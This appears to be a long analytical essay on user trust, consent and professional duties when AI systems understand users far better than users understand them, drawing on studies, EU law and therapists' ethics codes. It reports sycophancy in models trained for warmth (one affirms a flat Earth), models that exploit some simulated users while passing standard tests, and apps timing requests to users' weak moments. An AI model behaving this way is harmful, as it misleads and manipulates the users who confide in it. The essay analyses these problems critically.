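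People trust a chatbot somewhat more when it is warm, but they care more about competence. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studied 115 people, mostly students, who chatted with versions of Gemini 2.0. For about half of the participants, the researchers told the model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. The researchers found no sign that the benefit of warmth depended on competence, so even an incompetent chatbot apparently gained trust by being friendly.

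The other participants met chatbots that differed in empathy. Trust in the chatbot was about half a point higher when it showed that it had worked out what the person was feeling. When it appeared to share the feeling, it seemed more human, but trust didn't change. This fits the argument well, since the behavior that raised trust was the one that displays a model of the user.

A chatbot's warmth can also lead people to accept wrong answers. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a warm or a neutral chatbot, which gave wrong answers to three of them. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, and the chatbot chose a kind of mosquito instead of the correct answer, a tigress. People agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot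 was warm than when it was neutral.

Participants could check the answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether they checked depended mostly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Neither habit follows O'Neill's advice, because neither depends on evidence about the particular answer.

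Agreement may sway people more than a friendly tone does. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which online readers had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to make amends.

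In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that flattery also raised participants' trust in the model's performance by 6% in one experiment and 8% in another, and their moral trust in it by 6% and 9%. These increases are modest, but if the flattering advice was worse, trust moved in the wrong direction. The 2026 version adds that a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right people felt or to their willingness to make amends. Flattery had a stronger effect on participants who saw their adviser as more objective, so seeming impartial may make a flattering chatbot more influential.

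Personalisation has affected trust less than one might expect. In the flood-barrier experiment, where neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer, Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted the assistant more were more likely to follow it. But neither warmth nor references to the person's background influenced people by raising their trust. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly relied on the assistant more, although they didn't trust it more.

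In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people noticed the personalisation, but repeated contact seems to have mattered more. By the end, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than a friend or an expert. Repeated contact is normally a good basis for trust because it provides evidence, but here it provided very little, since five days is usually too short to tell whether relationship advice was right.

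### Can a system fake the signs without meaning to?

The second premise is mostly true, and it doesn't require a system to intend anything. Harmless hoverflies came to look like wasps because birds ate more of the ones that didn't. Training on users' approval can shape an AI system in a similar way, by favouring replies that make people feel understood. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to prevent this, since people prefer flattering models and want to use them again.

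Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, showed that a model can seem better intentioned while becoming less accurate. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. They rewrote the replies in a set of real conversations to be warmer, keeping the content the same as far as possible, and trained five models on the result. The warmer models' error rates on factual and medical questions were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user mentioned being sad. For example, one warm model told a user who was feeling down that they were right about the Earth being flat.

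Training the models to be cold did not have this effect, so the warmth itself probably caused it. The models are old, and the study didn't measure whether people trusted the warmer ones more. But if newer models behave similarly, warmth could be a sign of slightly less reliable advice.

These models had no information about their particular users, which weakens the argument as a case against the modelling asymmetry. General friendliness is enough to make a sign unreliable. A model of the individual mainly helps a system choose the right sign and avoid overdoing it, which could matter because people notice crude flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), moderately supportive replies to people's conflicts were rated higher than critical ones on qualities such as trust, but ratings fell when the support became excessive. A system that could predict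 a particular user's limit could stay just below it.

### Do the signs lose their value?

If a sign is equally likely to come from a trustworthy system and an untrustworthy one, seeing it shouldn't change how much anyone trusts the system. But people may keep treating it as evidence for a long time.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that readers treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. An apology, for example, means less if it took no effort. Without a label, readers don't seem to adjust enough for possible AI use. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that they still form overly positive impressions of the writers, even though many people now use AI to write. Users may therefore be most at risk when a sign has stopped being informative but most people haven't realised.

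A sign that can be faked can still be useful if people check it. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) presents a game in which mimics try to pass as something they aren't and their targets decide how hard to check. If hardly anyone is faking, checking isn't worth the effort, so faking increases until it is. The amount of faking therefore depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, and it can stay quite low if their checks are moderately accurate. However, this assumes that mimics choose whether to risk being caught. A system that learned a warm manner in training makes no such choice, so the checks would have to influence its developer.

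### Doctors, parents and con artists

Children, patients and clients often trust people who understand them much better than they understand those people. A doctor may realize from a few answers that a patient is hiding how much he drinks, while the patient can't tell whether the doctor's diagnosis is sound. If the asymmetry alone made trust unreasonable, patients couldn't reasonably trust their doctors.

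Patients can reasonably trust a doctor who understands them better than they understand the doctor, which is a good reply to the claim that trust requires equal understanding. But con artists also understand their victims better than their victims understand them, so the asymmetry can't be what makes it reasonable to trust the doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is *justified*, for instance by good evidence, from trust that is *well-grounded* because the other person is in fact trustworthy. A small child's trust in a loving parent is well-grounded, though the child has hardly considered the evidence. An adult choosing an AI adviser can't count on being that lucky, and so needs some evidence that the adviser is trustworthy.

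The patient also knows roughly what doctors want, because he is human too. He can guess that the doctor wants to go home on time and avoid being sued. He knows much less about what training has led an AI system to do. In both cases, he can rely on evidence from outside the conversation, including the professional duties that bind the doctor.

### Which outside supports exist for AI?

Someone who buys a car with a good guarantee doesn't need to read the dealer's face. Track records, audits, liability and reputation can support trust in the same way. All four exist for AI systems, but they have weaknesses when the system adapts to its user.

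Even a long track record belongs to a particular version of an AI system. Mythos 5 and its successor behaved very differently in the same simulated tests. Test scores are also a limited guide. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists performance on specific test sets among the signals that can fail to reflect actual trustworthiness.

Audits help only if they can reach unfavourable conclusions. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* says a good audit can reveal both trustworthiness and untrustworthiness, and so gives people reasons to grant or refuse trust. Government testers such as AISI examine some models, and companies publish their own assessments, but outsiders often can't verify what happened inside a lab. Personalised behaviour is especially hard to audit because an auditor who opens a new account sees only how the system treats a new user. The small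 models that learned to exploit 2% of their simulated users scored normally on standard tests.

Companies can be liable for what their chatbots say. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong information about a discounted fare. This kind of claim works when a customer can point to a false statement and a loss. It would be much harder to bring a case against a company whose assistant had gently steered someone for a year towards decisions that suited the company.

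The asymmetry damages reputation more than any other support for trust. Companies whose products harm people should get a bad reputation, but this happens only if people notice the harm. Participants in Cheng's experiments were more willing to return to the chatbot that had flattered them, so a flattering product could gain a better reputation than an honest one.

None of these supports removes the need for trust, since somebody has to trust the auditor. A University of Cambridge lecture argues that people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete. A follower of Baier might add that a person who checks everything isn't trusting at all. This hardly matters to most users, who only need to know whether they can safely depend on the system.

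### Do people want an AI to understand them this well?

Many people seem to like having an AI system read them, as long as they know who will use the information. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that infers things about people from their ChatGPT histories, such as their habits, relationships and goals. They showed 18 regular users what the tool had inferred about them and collected ratings of 215 inferences. Participants considered 77% of them accurate, mostly felt curious, and rated their comfort at 4 out of 5 on average.

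Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged only 1.7 for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. "Oh, my God, it knows," said a woman whom the tool had described as possibly socially isolated. Some inferences bothered people because they were wrong. People agreed that others were right but saw no reason for the system to have that information. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, didn't think it needed to remember anything about family.

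Participants were fairly comfortable with the AI company using the inferences to improve conversations (3.8 out of 5), but much less so with advertisers using them (2.6) or with outside services acting on them (2.3). The study was small, and people who agree to analyse their chat histories for research may be unusually relaxed about privacy. ChatGPT hadn't necessarily made the same inferences as the tool.

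*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) found that people trusted an agent less, and were less willing to use it, when it personalised its behaviour without regard to their privacy preferences. This gives companies a reason to respect those preferences, but only when users can see what the agent does with their information. A company could also avoid losing users' trust by making the personalisation harder to notice.

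## Is consent meaningful when the AI understands the user far better than the reverse?

A person can give meaningful consent to an AI system that understands them much better than they understand it. Their consent becomes doubtful when the system uses that understanding to get them to agree, or when the company treats their agreement as covering things they never had in mind.

In a hypothetical case, Lena has been using a companion app for a few weeks when she tells it that she has been lonely since moving to a new city. The app replies kindly, then asks to remember all their conversations permanently so that it can get to know her better. She taps "yes". Whether her consent is valid depends on facts she may not be able to see.

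### What valid consent requires

The most influential account of consent comes from medicine. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) gives three conditions for an autonomous action: the person intends it, understands it and isn't under someone else's control. A later encyclopedia entry, *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995), lists more detailed requirements for consent: the patient must be competent to decide, decide voluntarily, understand the information that matters to the decision and authorise the treatment rather than just go along with it.

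Any of these conditions could fail in Lena's case. If she were 11 years old, she wouldn't be competent to decide, though being lonely doesn't make an adult incompetent. If the app threatened to erase her companion unless she agreed, her agreement wouldn't be voluntary. If the app didn't mention that company staff read stored conversations, she would lack information most people would want. And if it treated her silence as a "yes", she wouldn't have authorised anything.

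Beauchamp and Faden also say that "informed consent" can mean either a person's autonomous authorisation or an approval that satisfies an institution's rules. A mature teenager may understand and choose a treatment but be too young to give legal consent, while an adult may sign a valid form without reading it. In a 1982 survey they cite, only 26% of American doctors mentioned permission or agreement when asked what informed consent meant. Lena's tap may satisfy the company's rules, but it doesn't show that she made an autonomous choice.

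### Doctors know more than their patients

Patients can give valid consent to an operation even though the surgeon knows far more about it than they do. If consent required complete understanding, nobody could give it. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, argue that consent can't be fully specific or explicit. In their view, a person who consents waives certain rights in a limited way. A patient who agrees to an operation waives the right not to be cut open by this surgeon for this purpose, and keeps all their other rights.

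Manson and O'Neill see consent mainly as protection against abuses such as deceit and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes their argument that patients don't need to hear about every risk, as long as they can easily get the information when they suspect abuse. This standard may ask too little of doctors, who seem to have a duty to explain again when a patient has misunderstood a serious risk, even if nobody tried to mislead the patient. It would also protect Lena poorly, since she has little reason to suspect an app that is good at seeming kind.

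Still, in medicine, unequal knowledge doesn't void consent by itself. Lena doesn't need to know how a neural network works to consent, just as a patient doesn't need to know how an anaesthetic works.

Lena's position differs from a patient's because a surgeon's extra knowledge is mostly about bodies and operations, whereas the app's may include how she makes decisions. But experienced doctors also learn how to phrase things so that patients agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who puts the hopeful news at the beginning and end of a prognosis. It leaves open how far this undermines consent, but suggests that consent needs to be more robust when the stakes are high, and when the practitioner has a conflict of interest or works unsupervised. A company that earns more as Lena grows more attached to its app has such a conflict, and nobody supervises her conversations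 with the app.

### When users don't know what the system will infer

Suppose Lena agreed to let an app remember what she tells it. After a year of conversations, the app might infer that she is depressed, or that she spends most freely on Sunday evenings. The company couldn't have warned her about every such inference, because it may not know what its model will infer. So she seems to have lacked the information that valid consent requires.

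But people always reveal more than they say. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses an "Inference Principle", on which someone who waives their right to privacy over some information also waives it over whatever others infer from it. If Lena tells a friend that she has stopped going to parties and the friend guesses that she is unhappy, the friend has done nothing wrong. In medicine, bioethicists generally accept that people can give informed consent to a drug trial before researchers have been able to identify all the side effects, as long as they know that some risks are unknown.

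These replies justify making an inference better than they justify using it. Suppose the app infers that Lena is loneliest on Sundays. If it asks on Monday how her weekend was, it is using its memory for the purpose she agreed to. If the company uses the same inference to offer her a more expensive subscription on Sunday evening, it is using what she confided for a different purpose. So people can validly consent to unknown inferences if the request clearly limits how the company will use them, but a promise to use them "to improve our services" sets almost no limit.

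### When the system picks the moment

Now suppose the company uses the memory only for conversation, and consider two versions that differ only in how the app chooses when to ask. In one, it asks every user after 20 conversations, and Lena's twentieth happens to fall on that evening. Her consent seems sound. In the other, the system has learned that Lena agrees to more after talking about something painful, so it waits for such a moment.

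Lena sees the same screen in both versions, and a fuller description of the memory feature wouldn't help her tell them apart. The second version is worse because of Beauchamp and Faden's condition on control, which requires that agreement not be "controlled by influences that engineer the outcome".

One might reply that every request has to come at some moment, and that someone who has just described being lonely has a better reason than most to want a companion that remembers her. Sadness also doesn't usually stop people from thinking. Bioethicists worry about "undue inducement", an offer so attractive that people can't weigh its risks, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who have examined the idea think this happens less often than bioethicists fear. In the trials described earlier, personal information added little to an AI's influence on political opinions,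 though those trials mostly tested what the AI said, not when it asked.

A well-chosen moment doesn't void consent on its own. It matters more whether Lena would give the same answer the next morning. If she wouldn't, the company has permanent permission based on a passing mood. The company can't know how Lena would have answered at another time, but it could ask a random half of its users at breakfast and the rest in the evening, then compare how many in each group agree and how many later change their minds. If it found a large difference and kept asking in the evening, it would have trouble defending the consent it collected.

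A system trained on which requests succeed could learn to wait for painful moments without anyone at the company planning it, much as the models in the experiment by Williams and colleagues learned which simulated users to treat differently.

### When the relationship changes the user

Suppose instead that the app asked Lena at a neutral time. A year later, she talks to it every night, sees fewer people and says she couldn't do without it. When she agreed, she couldn't have known what wanting this would be like. Philosophers call an experience *transformative* when it changes someone's knowledge or values in ways they can't grasp beforehand. Lena's satisfaction is weak evidence that she chose well, because the relationship produced it.

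However, people validly agree to marry or have children without knowing who they will become. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to defend consent to such experiences. Some philosophers think consent is valid if the person had a fair chance to understand the experience and nobody defrauded them. Others think it is valid if the person knows they understand the experience poorly and goes ahead anyway. On either view, Lena's consent could be valid if the app had told her, for example, that many users come to rely on it more than they expected.

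The comparison with parenthood is weak in one respect, because a company may train an app to increase the time people spend with it, whereas nobody designs a baby to keep its parents at home. If the app encourages Lena to join a choir and she comes to love singing, the change in her seems harmless. But her permission to store conversations doesn't justify the app in discouraging her because people with fewer friends use it more.

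Asking Lena again every year would help only partly, because by then the app will have influenced her. She could protect herself better by setting a condition at the start, such as having the app's memory expire after a year unless she has talked it over with her sister. People already do something similar with advance directives, which bind their future selves to decisions about medical care.

### Undue influence and unfair terms

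Courts dealt with unequal influence long before AI. Under the doctrine of *undue influence*, a court can set aside an agreement or gift if one party improperly influenced the other. English courts presume influence in some relationships, such as those between solicitor and client or doctor and patient. In other relationships, the weaker party has to show that they placed trust and confidence in the stronger one. If the transaction also needs explaining, as when someone gives away most of their savings, the stronger party then has to show that the weaker one decided freely. Evidence that the weaker party received independent advice can support this.

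In *Allcard v Skinner*, an English case from 1887, a woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given it a large part of her fortune. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. The judges did not think the head of the sisterhood had acted dishonestly, but most of them thought the woman could have recovered what was left of the money if she hadn't waited until about six years after leaving to sue.

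The doctrine suits Lena's situation in that she wouldn't need to prove that anyone deceived her. But courts don't presume influence between a companion app and its user, so she would have to show that she trusted the app, and it's unclear whether a court would treat this as trust in the company behind it. The doctrine also deals mainly with contracts and gifts. Lena would have a much stronger case if she had signed her flat over to the company, because that would need much more explaining than permission to store conversations.

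*Unconscionability* concerns harsh, one-sided terms. Solove (2024) explains in *Murky Consent* that American courts may refuse to enforce a term that was unconscionable when the parties made the contract, but they rarely do. A hidden term that let the company sell Lena's conversations would be more likely to qualify than the memory feature itself. American courts haven't even settled whether privacy notices are contracts.

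### Data protection law and inferences

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has more detailed rules for consent, which must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". As Solove describes, consent isn't free if a person can't refuse it, or withdraw it later, without suffering for it. Companies also generally can't deny a service to people who refuse data use that the service doesn't need. If the app stopped talking to users who refused permanent memory, regulators would probably presume that Lena's consent wasn't free, unless the company could show that the service needed it.

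The GDPR also treats consent as doubtful where there is a "clear imbalance" between the two sides. A large modelling asymmetry is arguably such an imbalance, but regulators have applied the idea mainly to relationships such as employment, and Solove complains that it does little to help ordinary consumers.

A company may not need the user's consent. The GDPR lets organisations process some personal data without it if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so. AI companies often rely on this provision for training, though the legality of doing so is disputed. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on a package of changes (press release *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council's text would explicitly allow companies to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The changes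 aren't law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

Under the GDPR, people have weaker rights to see, correct and delete inferences about them than they have over the data they supply, partly because companies can invoke trade secrets. Wachter and Mittelstadt therefore call inferences "economy class" personal data in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. Legal scholars dispute whether inferences count as personal data at all. That dispute may continue, because the Council would keep the current definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Court of Justice has also held that data protection law isn't meant to ensure that organisations evaluate people accurately. Lena may find it easier to have a conversation deleted than to contest the conclusion that she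 is depressed.

In 2019 Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right covering "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and ones that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to justify it by explaining why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards.

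This would move much of the work from Lena to the company, which is better placed to do it. But the proposal fits a company that decides in advance what to infer, such as a lender that scores applicants. An LLM can infer things about its user mid-conversation without anyone having asked it to. A company could still justify the kinds of inference it acts on, and it would find it very hard to justify timing a request for when Lena is likely to agree.

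### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act deals with the timing problem more directly. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques (manipulation in roughly the sense discussed earlier) if four conditions all hold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set them out:

1. Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
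2. The system uses one of these techniques.
3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Parts of the guidelines fit Lena's case closely. They list messages tailored to someone's personal data or vulnerabilities as an example of a manipulative technique. The ban can apply even if the company didn't intend to manipulate her, since it also covers systems that learn to manipulate from their training data or from human feedback. Regulators usually consider the effect on an average person, but they can look at a particular individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. To make an informed decision, people must understand the "possible effects of the AI system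 on their behaviour", which Lena almost certainly didn't.

The fourth condition is the main obstacle. Letting an app store conversations probably won't cause significant harm by itself. The Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up slowly, so Lena might have a case if she had become isolated and ill after a year. She would then need evidence of a plausible link between the app's techniques and her illness. The guidelines also recommend reading the ban narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

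A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Loneliness isn't on that list, although many lonely people would qualify on other grounds. According to the same article, neither ban covers "lawful persuasion", which includes persuasion that is transparent and facilitates free and informed consent. That is little help when the dispute is over whether consent was free and informed.

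Both bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and penalties could be imposed from that August, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act and new transparency rules on 2 August 2026. Those rules require chatbots to make clear that they are AI, which Lena already knew, but they don't require the app to tell her why it asked her at that moment.

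### Treating consent as murky

Solove thinks the law should stop trying to make privacy consent genuine, because most of it never will be. Few people read privacy notices. Short notices leave out what matters and long ones are too complicated, and even experts can't say what an algorithm will do with someone's data. But Solove doesn't want to abolish consent, because he thinks people should have some say over their data. His compromise is "murky consent", which gives a company only a weak and limited licence.

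The licence would give the company four duties: to obtain consent appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk. A court then wouldn't need to decide how free Lena's "yes" was. The app could remember her stories for later conversations, but the company couldn't use her loneliness to sell her things.

The duty about expectations may be less reliable than the others. People who don't understand an AI system have a poor idea of what to expect from it, and if most companies began selling to users in their worst moments, users might come to expect that too. Users would have to rely more on the duty of loyalty for protection.

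### Which remedies would help?

Showing users what a system has inferred about them would help most with inferences they don't know about. TalkTuner, a display built by Chen and colleagues, does this for a few attributes. But it wouldn't do much about the timing of the app's request, because Lena already knows she is lonely. The app could tell her that it is asking now because people in her state tend to agree. That might make her less likely to agree, though shoppers still chose sponsored products when they were labelled.

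A cooling-off period suits the timing problem better. Consumers in the EU can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days. Similarly, Lena's permission could take effect only if she confirmed it a few days later. She should be able to confirm it on a plain form outside the app, since the app might otherwise use those days to persuade her. However, this delay can't protect her from changes that take a year.

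Easy withdrawal helps with slower changes, but only if Lena wants to withdraw. The GDPR requires companies to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it, but the more the app remembers, the more she loses by deleting its memory. If the company keeps its inferences about her, deleting the conversations also achieves less than it seems to. She would lose less by leaving if she could delete only some memories or take them to another app, but the GDPR's right to transfer data is weaker for inferences.

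Independent advice could help with all three problems, and courts already give it weight in undue influence cases. But few people would hire a solicitor to advise them on a chat app's settings. A friend could advise Lena for free, and a consumer organisation could recommend settings for everyone, though neither would know what the system had inferred about her.

Some protections could apply regardless of what a user agrees to, as certain professional rules do. The law could forbid companies from using what people confide to a companion app to time sales pitches, and guarantee that users can always leave and delete their data. These rules would protect Lena even if she never read about them. But they have to be the same for everyone, and lawmakers may write them badly.

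Using every remedy for every request would be a mistake. Solove warns that people who face too many consent requests stop thinking about any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that a busy nurse taking blood needn't explain every tiny risk of a clean needle. An app that wants to remember Lena's favourite films can simply ask, but storing her most private conversations permanently should require a delay and a way to withdraw consent.

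### Is it paternalistic to limit what people can agree to?

Rules that nobody can waive take a choice away from adults. Solove accepts that some people do want to trade their data for discounts, and thinks autonomy includes some freedom to make choices that aren't in one's best interests. Lena might know exactly what the company does, think about it for a week, and still choose a free app that sells her things when she is sad over a paid one. It can seem insulting to tell her she can't have it.

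Some limits on choice protect later choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can't sell themselves into slavery, and suggests that the same may apply to joining a medical trial they could never leave. A guaranteed right to delete the app's memory stops Lena only from giving up that right, and lets her change her mind about everything else.

The modelling asymmetry adds a more specific reason not to let users waive the rule against exploiting their weak moments, because the app could ask for the waiver in a weak moment. Whatever made Lena's first "yes" doubtful would make the waiver doubtful too, so the rule would fail the people it was meant to protect. Users who would have waived it after careful thought do lose something, but a company can't easily tell them apart from the rest and has little reason to try.

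This argument justifies only narrow rules, which would stop companies from using their model of a person to get that person's agreement and require them to let people withdraw it later. It doesn't justify banning companion apps or permanent memory. If Lena wants to trade her conversations for a cheaper subscription, understands the terms, and agrees on a plain form the next morning, it's hard to see why the law should stop her.

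## What can professions with one-sided psychological insight teach?

Psychotherapists work under rules that their clients can't waive, because a therapist learns far more about a client than the client learns in return. Most of these rules would suit an AI system that people confide in, though some would need changing. A therapist who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise, but an AI system has no such right, so the rules would be harder to enforce.

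### Why the client is exposed and the therapist isn't

A client may tell a therapist about an affair, a debt and a fear of dying, and never learn whether the therapist is married. Therapists withhold such details on purpose, because the session is for the client's problems and many therapists think people speak more freely to someone whose opinions they don't know. After a year, the therapist may be able to predict which subjects the client will avoid and what would make them give in to a request. This asymmetry is part of the treatment, which clients pay for because it helps them.

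Therapists also gain influence they haven't earned. Sigmund Freud used the term *transference* for patients' tendency to transfer feelings and expectations from earlier relationships, especially with their parents, to the therapist. For example, a man whose father was never satisfied may try anxiously to please a therapist who has never criticised him. Not all psychologists accept Freud's explanation, but the ethical rules depend only on the observation that patients often come to love, fear or rely on a therapist more than the therapist's conduct explains.

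People who believe that an AI companion has come to care about them may be doing something similar to transference in therapy. Therapists are trained to notice transference and discuss it with the client. A companion app may instead reply affectionately, especially if its developer trained it on users' approval.

### What therapists owe their clients

The American Psychological Association (APA) is the main professional body for psychologists in the United States. APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) has five general principles, which are only goals, and a much longer list of standards that APA can enforce. APA published a draft of a new code in December 2024, and 66 groups commented on it, according to the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025).

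Standard 4.01 requires psychologists to protect confidential information, and 4.02 requires them to explain the limits of confidentiality, normally at the start. Standard 4.05 lets them disclose information without consent only where the law requires it or allows it for a valid purpose, such as protecting someone from harm. Standard 6.02 requires them to plan for what will happen to their records if they stop practising.

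Standard 3.08 forbids exploiting clients. Standard 3.06 requires psychologists to refuse a role if their other interests, including financial ones, could impair their judgement. Standard 3.05 covers "multiple relationships", such as being both someone's therapist and their landlord. A second relationship breaks the rule if it could reasonably be expected to impair the psychologist's work or lead to exploitation, even if the psychologist intends no harm.

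Standard 10.05 bans sex with current clients, and the client's consent is no defence. Standard 10.08 extends the ban for at least two years after therapy ends. Even then, the psychologist may start such a relationship only in the most unusual circumstances, and must be able to show that it isn't exploitative. So the code treats the therapist's advantage as outlasting the treatment.

Therapists in training work under supervision, and many experienced ones still discuss their cases with a colleague, who may notice that they have become too fond of or too angry with a client. Under Standard 10.10, a psychologist should stop treatment when the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed, and should normally prepare the client first. Since many therapists charge by the session, this rule can cost them money.

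APA can expel members who break the code, and state licensing boards can stop them from practising. *Ethical and Legal Issues for Mental Health Professionals* cites a 1991 finding that dual relationships, including sexual ones, accounted for most of the boards' disciplinary actions. This is evidence that the boards enforce the rules, but also that some licensed professionals still break them.

### When insight serves someone else

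Psychologists can also use what they know about people on behalf of a third party. After the September 11 attacks, some helped American interrogators, and two, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, designed the CIA programme that included waterboarding. In 2005 an American Psychological Association task force decided that psychologists could ethically assist in national security interrogations. Supporters argued that a psychologist in the room could stop an interrogation from becoming abusive.

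In July 2015 David Hoffman, a lawyer APA had hired to investigate, reported that APA officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the ethics guidance loose. Some of the people he named disputed this and sued. In August 2015, APA's governing council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from conducting, advising on or being present at national security interrogations. The ban does not cover ordinary police work.

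The American Psychological Association banned psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations, even humane ones. The ban makes sense if someone who works for the interrogator can't be relied on to protect the detainee. A similar rule for AI would stop a system that people confide in from also working for their insurer or the police, however well it behaved in each role.

Standard 1.03 of the code also covers conflicts between a psychologist's ethics and an employer's demands. The psychologist must state their commitment to the code and try to resolve the conflict. A 2010 amendment added that nobody may use this standard to justify violating human rights. Developers could train an AI model to raise objections too, but the company that received them would also control the model's next version.

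In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what people now call the Goldwater Rule, which bars psychiatrists from giving a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak. The rule followed a 1964 survey in which the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he wasn't, and the magazine put that number on its cover. Goldwater sued and won $75,000 in punitive damages.

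Critics think that the rule silences experts when the public most needs to hear them, and that years of public behaviour can reveal more than an interview. These objections are reasonable when the person discussed is a president, but much weaker for private people, whose mental health is rarely anyone else's business.

A strict Goldwater Rule would make ordinary chatbots impossible, since an LLM infers things about its users without examining them or asking permission. A narrower rule could forbid a system from passing such inferences to others, for instance by telling an employer that a job applicant seems depressed. It could also cover people outside the conversation. If a user asks whether their former husband is a narcissist, the chatbot has only the user's account and shouldn't diagnose him from it, just as a careful psychiatrist wouldn't.

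### Could companies owe users loyalty?

A *fiduciary duty* is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone who depends on one's judgement. Lawyers owe it to their clients and trustees to their beneficiaries. It goes further than the doctrine of undue influence, because a fiduciary has to put the other person's interests first from the start.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that the law should treat some digital companies somewhat as it treats doctors. These companies invite people to trust them with personal information, they know much more about their users than users know about them, and users can't easily check what they do. Balkin would therefore give them duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, though more limited ones than a doctor's. They could still make money from data, but not by betraying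 users' trust.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company's directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If a companion app finds that users who get reminders to phone a friend spend less time on the app, dropping the reminders seems to serve shareholders, but a duty of loyalty to users favours keeping them. Khan and Pozen also doubted that such a duty could be both effective and modest. A strong duty would forbid the business model of companies that depend on targeted advertising, while a weak one would change little and might distract lawmakers from breaking up dominant firms.

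Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law. A company can't dump poison in a river even if its shareholders would gain, and if the law required loyalty to users, directors would have to comply with that too. Balkin also argued that this duty of loyalty could work alongside competition law.

The reply answers the legal objection well, but not the commercial one. Managers at the companion app would still profit from interpreting their duty narrowly. Outsiders can test a river for pollution, but they would struggle to learn why the reminders had stopped. The duty would probably work best alongside specific bans, such as the one on timing sales pitches.

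In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Anthony Aguirre and colleagues argue that developers should consider, while building a system, whose interests it serves, and should be open about conflicts of interest. This would matter especially for an AI agent that deals with others on someone's behalf. But disclosure alone is a weak form of loyalty, since a client gains little from a lawyer who admits to working for the other side.

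### Which rules would work for AI?

The rules on conflicts of interest transfer most easily. A therapist shouldn't sell insurance to a client, however good the policy, and a companion app could also avoid selling things to its users. The rules are harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because people use it as a tutor, shop and confidant, and a literal ban on multiple relationships would end the product. The rule could instead restrict how the assistant uses information. It could use what someone says about their divorce to comfort them, but not to choose which loans to show them the next day.

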